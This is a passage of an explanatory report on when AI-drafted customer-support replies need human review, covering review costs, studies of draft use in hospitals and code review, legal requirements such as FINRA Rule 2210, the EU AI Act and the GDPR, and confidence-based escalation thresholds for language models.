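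| Statement about a customer's legal rights | High | Poor if she gives up a claim or misses a deadline | One customer, but often repeated | Hard without legal knowledge | Text approved by a lawyer, or escalation |

The last two rows call for more than an ordinary employee's approval. The rule phL > c compares review only with no review, and a third option may be better than either. Suppose a false statement about legal rights costs $500, the AI makes one in 3% of drafts, and support employees catch a third of them. An unchecked draft has an expected cost of $15. A checked draft has an expected cost of $11, made up of $1 for the review and $10 for the errors the employee misses. If a trained employee can handle the case for $4 and is wrong 1% of the time, the expected cost is $9.

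A message may also fit more than one row. For example, a customer who asks when her replacement headphones will arrive may mention that the old pair became too hot to touch. The retailer should handle the whole message according to its most serious part, and it needs an automated check for safety and legal topics in routine questions. Sorting outputs into classes does not show which drafts within a class need attention.

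### What checking costs in practice

The retailer's $1 check assumes two minutes of work. The best measurements of such work come from hospitals. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who could start from an AI draft or a blank page. The median reply took 153 seconds when clinicians used a meaningful part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, a difference that was not statistically significant. When using the draft, they spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more on reading before they began.

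In more than half of the 529 replies that started from a draft, clinicians kept almost none of the draft. Those replies took a median of 171 seconds, longer than replies written from scratch. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of messages may have differed in difficulty. Replies that used the draft were longer (54 words compared with 34), and patients may have benefited from the extra detail even if the clinicians saved no time.

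At the retailer's wage of $30 an hour, 153 seconds costs $1.28, so a $1 check is plausible. The assumption that checking a draft costs only a quarter as much as handling the case without AI is less certain.

Other trials have produced similar results. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 American studies, seven of which took place in working hospital systems, and found no strong evidence that drafts saved time. On average, clinicians used 20% of the drafts or fewer. In one trial, reading time went up while reply time did not change. Clinicians nevertheless reported less mental effort and exhaustion. The seven studies in working hospital systems all used GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

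*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth College paper for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), uses a much larger dataset of 146,000 exchanges from a rural hospital system's patient portal. The researchers set aside 144,000 for training and built three test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. A judge model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted the content the clinician would have to add or delete.

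By this measure, the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26% on the partly synthetic set of 100 messages. Another clinician's replies, used as drafts, would have reduced edits by only 24%. Much of the expected editing may therefore reflect differences between clinicians rather than AI errors. An employee at the retailer might likewise rewrite a correct reply to suit her own style, which takes time without protecting the customer.

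Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training included such questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, whereas the clinician asked whether she could be pregnant.

Dartmouth's press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says that physicians may spend more time editing than writing, but the study did not measure editing time, and the release leaves that to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. The release also describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies, although Seegmiller and colleagues write that the hospital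 network does not allow them to use their models for live messages.

Time savings are more common when AI writes clinical notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted the time for review and editing, and found a significant reduction overall. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that small studies with unfavourable results may be missing. Sixteen of the studies reported a notable saving, and the exception measured replies to patients' messages. This may be because a clinician reviewing a note has just had the conversation it describes, while replying to a message requires a new decision.

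*The Checking Problem* makes a similar distinction. A tool saves money even if a person reviews everything when checking takes much less work than producing the output, as in copying details from a form. Full review removes that saving when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The amount of a $60 refund is easy to confirm, but checking whether a customer's broken headphones fall under the warranty may take nearly as much work as making the decision.

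### When output grows faster than review

Even a worthwhile check needs someone with time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

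Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
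| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. We would expect this pattern if reviewers handled the extra work by looking less closely, though a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully.

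He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This could mean that much of the earlier human review had added little, or that automated review replaced it well. But these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and it observed changes in review over time rather than testing them in an experiment.

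Research on open-source software also finds little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

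Reviewers of customer content probably face the same pressure, but the reassuring results on quality may not apply to their work. Developers can test code automatically before release and reverse a bad change afterwards, but a company cannot make a customer forget a promise. Many customers also never discover that an answer was wrong, so a low complaint rate at a support desk is weaker evidence of quality than a low rate of reversed code changes.

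AI also increases the volume of output more in some kinds of work than in others. The number of questions a support desk receives depends mostly on its customers, so AI changes who writes the answers more than how many there are. Marketing is closer to software, because a team that used to write ten product descriptions a day can generate hundreds. If nobody plans for the extra review, most of those descriptions may go online without anyone checking them.

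He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity together with output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Suppose the retailer doubles its AI drafts to 20,000 a week while its reviewers' weekly hours rise from 333 to 500. Checking every draft would leave 90 seconds for each instead of two minutes. Checking only refunds and account changes, at two minutes each, would take 67 hours. If the retailer lets employees with a long queue decide what to check carefully, they may hurry through refunds to keep up with questions about delivery times.

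## When does the law require a person?

The cost comparison suggests that the retailer can send its answers to ordinary questions without review, but the law sometimes removes that choice. A few laws require a qualified person to approve certain text before a company publishes it, and others give customers a right to reach a person. Disclosure laws require companies to reveal that they used AI. Liability law can make a company pay for a false statement, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

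Meeting one of these requirements does not satisfy the others. A company that clearly discloses that its support agent is a chatbot may still have to compensate a customer the chatbot misled. A retailer mainly faces disclosure and liability rules, while a bank or broker may face all four kinds.

### Approval before publication

American securities regulation has one of the most detailed approval requirements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for brokers, sets rules for what its member firms tell investors. Its Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages by audience. A retail investor is anyone who is not an institution, whether or not they have an account with the firm. A principal is a supervisor with the relevant FINRA registration.

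| Class of message | Recipients within 30 days | Review | Possible chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors | A principal must approve it before use, with some exceptions | A standard answer that recommends a fund |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors | The firm may review it after sending, under written procedures | A conversation about one customer's account |
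| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm may review it after sending, under written procedures | Answers on a site open only to pension funds |

Some retail communications can go out without prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and text that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. FINRA's FAQ gives a factual explanation of how a retirement account works as an example of such text. The firm must still supervise all these communications as it supervises correspondence, which means training staff, documenting the training and checking that staff follow the procedures.

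According to FINRA, a chatbot message can fall into any of the three classes, depending on its nature and how many people receive it. RumbergerKirk's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that an individual conversation is likely to be correspondence, while a standard answer that goes to more than 25 retail investors in a month is likely to be a retail communication. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which can give hundreds of customers the same advice in slightly different words. FINRA's answer does not specify how similar two replies must be to count as one communication.

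Suppose the invented retailer sold investments, and its bot recommended the same fund to 900 customers in a month. A principal would probably have to approve the wording before the bot sent it, so the firm would need templates for that answer. If the bot told those customers how to reset a password instead, the exception for non-promotional text should apply, and the firm could check a sample of the replies after the bot sent them.

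The firm must also keep a copy of each retail communication, the dates of its use, and the name of the principal who approved it. If no principal approved it in advance, the record must name the person who prepared or distributed it. When a model wrote the text and software sent it, the firm has to decide whom to name.

A July proposal, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), would drop the blanket requirement and let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need approval before use. The firm would consider factors such as the complexity of the product, whether the message recommends an investment, and any earlier problems with similar messages. Where it chose not to require approval, it would have to train staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it had done so. FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one reason for the change.

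Like the retailer's cost comparison, the proposal would concentrate reviewers' time on messages that could do more harm. FINRA accepts that the proposal may reduce oversight of some messages but does not expect a material loss of investor protection. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the existing requirement still applies. In October, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a different amendment to Rule 2210, on forecasts of investment performance, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

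FINRA also expects firms to monitor AI after they start using it. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary of FINRA's annual guidance, lists practices firms can use: reviewing prompts and outputs over time, keeping logs of both, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. The guidance also covers AI agents for the first time. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said in October 2026 that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". In IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, he adds that firms need accountable people who look at the results.

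Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is less prescriptive. Dechert (2026), another law firm, reports that the authority's new AI guidance uses examples of good and poor practice to explain firms' existing duties to retail customers.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act does not require a person to approve every AI output. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

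The high-risk category includes systems that sort job applicants or assess whether a person is creditworthy, but not normally a bot that answers questions about headphones. If the retailer let customers pay in instalments and used AI to decide who qualified, Article 14 would probably cover that system but not the support bot. For remote biometric identification, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

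None of these obligations applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. National Law Review reports that the regulation moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

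### A customer's right to reach a person

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives European consumers a right to human contact when they buy financial services at a distance. Member states had to apply its rules from 19 June 2026. If a bank uses an online tool such as a chatbot to explain a savings account, a customer who asks must be able to reach a person before signing the contract. In justified cases, the right continues after signing. The person must use the same language as the bank's pre-contract information.

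Under this right, a bank can still use a chatbot first, but it needs an employee to whom the chatbot can transfer the customer. DPD's chatbot told Ashley Beauchamp that it could not connect him to a human. If a bank's chatbot gave the same answer to someone choosing an account, the bank could be in breach. The directive would not have helped Beauchamp, because parcel delivery is not a financial service.

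Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any industry. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. A wrong answer about delivery times is not such a decision. Refusing a $60 refund might have legal effects if the customer was entitled to the money, but it is unclear which small consumer disputes Article 22 covers.

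A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments, so companies should check the current text before designing an automated process around it.

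Some countries go further than the EU rules. Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying entirely on automated support and lets customers ask for a person.

The United States appears to have no general federal right to a human support agent. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer customers to a person in the United States. The best-known state laws cover disclosure or high-stakes decisions, though legislatures consider new bills every session.

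From 1 January 2027, for example, California's privacy regulations let consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. The opt-out doesn't cover routine questions, such as where a customer's headphones are. In many cases, a company can avoid offering it by letting consumers appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

### Telling people that AI was used

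Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required a chatbot's provider to ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the chatbot, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. Emails signed "Sam", like those from Cursor's support bot, would probably fall short of this requirement if sent to a customer in the EU today without any other notice. Larger companies that breach Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

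Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August, according to FPF.

Article 50(4) requires companies to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company can therefore label the text instead of having a person review it. Ordinary product descriptions and private replies to customers probably fall outside the rule, but it could apply if the retailer published AI-written advice about a dangerous battery.

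The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains what companies should do if they rely on this exception. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs it must have a policy for reviewing content before publication. The policy must identify who has editorial responsibility, give their contact details, and describe the staff and procedures that make the review adequate. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures.

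The Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. The law firm Paul Weiss called them a draft in July 2026, while another firm, Cobalt, referred to them as published. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, they confirm that the labelling duty for text is narrower than the duty to mark AI output.

Several American states have their own disclosure laws. Maine's, passed in 2025, covers chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are human. Companies may use such a chatbot in trade only if they clearly tell the consumer that it is not a person.

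### Why a bot's lack of authority is not a full defence

Suppose the retailer's bot tells a shopper that she has 30 days to return her headphones, but the terms of sale allow only 14. The retailer could argue that it never authorised the bot to change the terms. If a court agreed, the shopper might have no contractual right to the 30 days.

She could still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, like the one Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. That claim depends on her reasonable reliance on a careless false answer, not on whether the bot changed the contract. If she waited until day 20 because of the bot's answer and the retailer then refused the return, she would lose up to $60.

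According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, how much reason a customer has to rely on a chatbot depends heavily on how the company presents it. She has much more reason to believe a bot that works inside her account, uses her name and states a payment deadline than one that gives opening hours on a public page. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may carry little weight if the bot answers without qualification and the company makes it hard to reach a human.

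Warnings helped the defendant in a 2025 defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about false output and had not believed the claim. A shopper who asks a store about its returns policy is in a different position, because the store is the natural place to get a reliable answer.

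Courts have so far decided few cases about companies' own support bots. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes only one ruling, *Moffatt*, although its headline suggests a settled trend. Its other example, Cursor, involved no court judgment. A company should therefore treat liability as a serious risk of uncertain size, particularly where its bot answers questions about a customer's account.

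### Messages the company must act on

A bot can also cause a legal problem without giving a false answer. A bank customer might write, "That transfer was not mine." If the bot replies with accurate advice about changing passwords but nobody opens a dispute, the bank may have failed to act on a legal notice. Mondaq compares two American rules that show why the details matter.

Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a bank must begin its error procedure after it receives a qualifying notice, spoken or written. The notice has to identify the customer and the account and explain why the customer believes there is an error. The bank can ask for written confirmation of a spoken notice within 10 business days, but the spoken notice starts the process. Whether a chatbot message counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers.

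Regulation Z covers billing errors on credit accounts such as credit cards. The customer must generally send a written notice to the lender's designated address, and it must arrive within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. A chat message may not meet those conditions. But if the lender's chatbot replies that it has opened a dispute, the customer has no reason to write to that address, and the 60 days may run out. The lender could then face a claim over the misleading reply even though it never received a valid notice.

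The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, described the same problems in a June 2023 document. It warned about chatbots that give inaccurate answers, fail to recognise disputes or leave customers without timely human help. The document expressly created no new obligations, but Mondaq suggests using the examples in it as test cases.

An employee who checks only whether a reply is true and polite could miss such a notice. Before launch, the company needs to decide which incoming messages must reach a particular team. It can then test the bot with phrases such as "I dispute this transaction" or "I revoke authorization" and check that each one creates a case in the right queue.

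### Is a signature enough?

The GDPR gives the clearest legal reason not to rely on a nominal sign-off. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have also examined whether human review was more than nominal. Uber said that employees had taken part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown their role was more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Adding an employee who simply follows the score does not take the process outside Article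 22.

California's regulations similarly count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires more than a signature, but it applies to the system's design rather than to each decision. A system whose output employees cannot understand or override fails the requirement, even if they sign every case. If employees can do both but become careless, the design may still comply while the company using it fails in its duty to provide competent, trained people.

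The exception in Article 50(4) is easier to satisfy on paper. The law requires a process of human review but doesn't define its quality. Bristows, a law firm, says the exception covers text that has undergone meaningful review, and the Commission's code refers to adequate review. But the code doesn't require companies to document the review of each text, so a regulator could examine a company's policy and staffing and still find it hard to prove that nobody had read a particular article.

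Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives customers a right to human intervention, which means contact with a person. A bank cannot satisfy it by having an employee sign off on the bot's answers without talking to the customer. An employee who pastes the bot's answers into replies to the customer might meet the wording of the right, but the bank would still have to explain the product adequately.

Under Rule 2210, a principal's signature meets the approval requirement but does not make a misleading message lawful. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them. A principal must approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA, but FINRA staff still found problems in 10% of the 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use between 2023 and 2025. The rate was 24% among the 4,501 filed before first use and 69% among filings by new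 firms in their first year.

These rates show that approval by a qualified, named person often leaves violations in place, even in an industry with a detailed rulebook. They do not show what share of errors the principals catch, because FINRA does not report how many errors the principals corrected before filing. The filed messages also overrepresent products and firms that FINRA considers riskier, and the figures do not separate minor omissions from serious misstatements.

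In a misrepresentation claim, a company can be liable for a false statement whether or not an employee approved it. A record of careful review may help the company argue that it took reasonable care, but the record needs to show what the employee checked. A log showing that she approved a refund reply after four seconds without opening the order may help the customer more than the company.

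## Can the system tell which cases to hand to a person?

Sorting outputs by stakes shows the hypothetical retailer where errors would do the most harm, but it does not identify the 30 drafts with a material error among the week's 1,000 on refunds and account changes. If the system could score how likely each draft is to be right, the retailer could hand drafts that score below a set threshold to a person and send the rest without review. For this to work, the scores would have to match how often the drafts are right.

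### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold by comparing two costs. Let r be the probability that a draft is right, E the cost of escalating the case and L the cost of an error. Sending the draft costs (1 − r)L on average, and escalating it costs E. Escalation is cheaper when E < (1 − r)L, which rearranges to:

r < 1 − E ÷ L

Escalation costs the retailer $4. For ordinary questions, where an error costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. For refunds and account changes, where an error costs $200, it is 1 − 4/200, or 98%. A refund draft that is 97% likely to be right has an expected loss of $6, so the retailer should escalate it. An ordinary answer that is equally likely to be right has an expected loss of 60 cents, so the retailer should send it.

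This rule assumes that the employee who takes over is always right. If she is right with probability q, escalating costs E + (1 − q)L, and the threshold falls to q − E ÷ L. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches the same formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one. If employees are right 95% of the time, the retailer's thresholds drop to 75% and 93%. At this desk, 97% of drafts are right, so escalating all 1,000 refunds and account changes would cost more and produce more errors (50 instead of 30).

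The retailer can also have an employee check and approve a draft, which costs $1, instead of handling the whole case, which costs $4. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in refund drafts, and employees who handle a case themselves are right 95% of the time. Approval is then the cheapest option for any refund draft that is between about 68% and 99.4% likely to be right. The retailer should hand cases below that range to an employee and send drafts above it without review.

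All these thresholds require calibrated scores, meaning that 90% of the drafts scored at 90% are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as a constant bias in the scores grows in either direction. If the retailer's scores run five points too high, its 98% threshold for refunds is effectively 93%. A refund draft that is 94% likely to be right would then go out with an expected loss of $12, when escalating it would have cost $4. The same bias does less harm on ordinary questions, where a draft that is 76% likely to be right would go out with an expected loss of $4.80, only 80 cents more than escalating it would cost.

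### An experiment with eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how language models make this choice when nobody has set a threshold for them. They gave eight models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, four main tasks based on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

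Each model first made its prediction, then saw it again and decided whether to act on it or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini, at 53%, acted on predictions barely better than a coin toss. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds over 100% because their fitted escalation rates stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

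The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A retailer that checked only the overall average could miss serious overconfidence about one kind of request.

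Instructions helped some models more than others. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower expected cost when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
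| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained the Qwen model on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. The trained model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do anyway, so the retailer still needs a reliable estimate of r.

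Every prediction in the experiment had two possible answers and a recorded human decision to compare it with, and the costs were known and fixed. A reply about headphones can contain an amount, a deadline and a promise, and any of them can be wrong. These models' thresholds are therefore a poor guide for a support desk, but because they differed between models, it is worth testing any model's escalation behaviour before relying on it, and again after changing models.

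### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the number is often too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chances of resolving research-level mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for consistency, notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

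But Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model gave high estimates more often to problems it solved than to problems it failed to solve. The estimates were therefore useful for ranking problems, even though the numbers themselves were wrong. A company can correct such estimates by checking a sample of drafts, but it can't correct scores whose order is random. If the retailer found that drafts with a stated confidence of 95% were right only 85% of the time, it could treat 95% as 85%.

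An alternative is to use token probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes and which some providers let customers see. If the model has to choose between "yes" and "no" on a refund, the probability of "yes" could serve as the score. The probability of a whole reply is harder to interpret because it depends on wording as well as facts. For example, "14 days" and "two weeks" split the probability between them even though both are correct.

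Studies disagree about which signal is better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence failed a validity test in seven leading models and that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one earlier study that favoured stated confidence, one that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and one that found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence. It also shows that which signal appears better can change with how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. The retailer would have to compare the signals on its own drafts.

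Training can improve calibration, but the scores remain less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method on models that answered each question several times. The score was the average confidence stated with the most common answer. On questions like those in the training data, training reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points. On other questions, the gap fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is far too wide for a threshold of 98%.

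### Agreement among repeated answers

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. The retailer could generate five drafts and compare the refund amount in each. If all five give $60, the amount seems more reliable than if they give three different figures.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this idea with 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected. They put each question, either graduate-level multiple choice or competition mathematics, to a model 50 times. More agreement went with more correct answers, but only weakly. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

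The model that gave the most consistent answers was not the most accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was that consistent in 62% of the results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A smaller test on Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement answers, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

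These questions are much harder than most that a retailer receives, and Ding notes that a few may have had a wrong answer key. Models also tended to avoid option D whatever it contained, which accounted for some of their agreement. The error rates will not carry over to support replies, but the retailer's five drafts could probably also agree on a mistake, since they would all draw on the same document.

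Measuring agreement also multiplies the computing required. Ding found that stopping as soon as the answers converged needed 60% fewer answers on average, with no increase in errors. On 50 of the questions, Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence and with the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 and 0.19), but the sample was too small to show which measure is best.

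### A separate predictor of errors

A company can combine several weak signals by training a small statistical model to predict when the language model is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one for content moderation, in which a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The language model answered with one of four numbers, meaning "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "unclear rule". The predictor used the probabilities of these answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers. Bachar and colleagues trained the predictor on examples with known correct decisions and set the threshold on a separate group of examples.

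A ranking's score is the probability that it places a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. For GPT-4o-mini's decisions on text, the predictor scored 93%, compared with 84% for the best single signal. The predictor escalated 148 of about 900 answers, while a rule based on the gap between the two most probable tokens escalated 331.

On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the predictor's ranking was better for GPT-4o-mini (89% compared with 84%) but worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (68% compared with 75%). Asking the language models to reason step by step raised their confidence and worsened their calibration, so the researchers left those results out of the main comparison.

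Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut the cost for GPT-4o-mini on text from $132 to $38, but their formula overstates the saving. It adds the cost of each review and each missed error, then subtracts the loss avoided whenever a reviewer catches an error. Caught errors are already excluded from the missed errors, so the subtraction counts the same benefit twice. Without it, the total is roughly $120 to $130, about the same as the $127 cost of trusting every answer.

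The saving was small because a review was assumed to cost 64% as much as an error, which made escalation worthwhile only for answers less than 36% likely to be right. At the retailer, escalation costs 20% as much as an error for ordinary questions and 2% as much for refunds, so a predictor of the same quality could save far more.

The retailer's predictor could also use facts about the case, such as whether the search found a current policy and whether the customer has several open orders. Employees would need to label drafts as right or wrong to train it. If 3% of drafts are wrong, they would have to check 10,000 to collect 300 errors.

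### Fixed triggers and reasons for escalating

A fixed trigger escalates a case regardless of its confidence score. The retailer could escalate every message about an overheating battery, every refund above $500 and every case with a missing return record. A trigger can catch a wrong draft with a high confidence score, which would otherwise be let through. But the retailer pays $4 for each correct draft it escalates.

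An amount is easy to read from the payment command, but recognising a topic may require a language model, which can miss some cases. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers and routes them in a regulated industry. In its developers' own tests, more than 90% of the cases the agent handed over needed a person, and it handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed one. It could still miss almost one in ten of those cases, so a company that uses such an agent for battery safety may want to add a simple word filter.

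Knowing why a case was escalated helps managers as well as the employee who takes over. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for exchanges between people and AI agents, has the agent record a reason such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies, or a limit on its authority. Managers can then count how often each reason occurs. If many of the retailer's returns cases are escalated for insufficient evidence, a document may be missing from the search index, and adding it could prevent more escalations than changing the threshold.

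Sometimes the system needs only one fact from a person. In an example from CHAP, a customer with two active orders asks to cancel one without saying which. The agent sends an employee a short question with a list of possible answers, then completes the task itself. The protocol allows a default answer if nobody replies in time, which may suit a question about wording but not one about which order to cancel.

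Some evidence suggests that partial human input can be enough. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted reviewers' scores for up to 3,408 scientific papers from AI ratings on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Adding human ratings on three well-chosen aspects made the predictions about as accurate as using human ratings on all ten. The most useful aspects were those where the AI ratings did not track differences in human judgement and those differences affected the final score. But a language model had extracted the human ratings from existing reviews, so the test did not show that people would work this way in practice. For a refund, this approach might mean asking an employee only whether the headphones arrived undamaged.

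### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system completes without a person. To judge a confidence score, a company can sort drafts from highest to lowest score and calculate what share of the unreviewed drafts is wrong at each level of coverage. Researchers plot these figures as a risk–coverage curve.

Suppose the retailer does this for its 9,000 ordinary questions, and the 5% of drafts with the lowest confidence contain half of the 270 errors. The last column adds the cost of escalations to the cost of the remaining errors, assuming employees make no mistakes.

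| Coverage | Escalated cases | Wrong replies sent | Error rate among unreviewed replies | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 270 | 3.0% | $5,400 |
| 95% | 450 | 135 | 1.6% | $4,500 |
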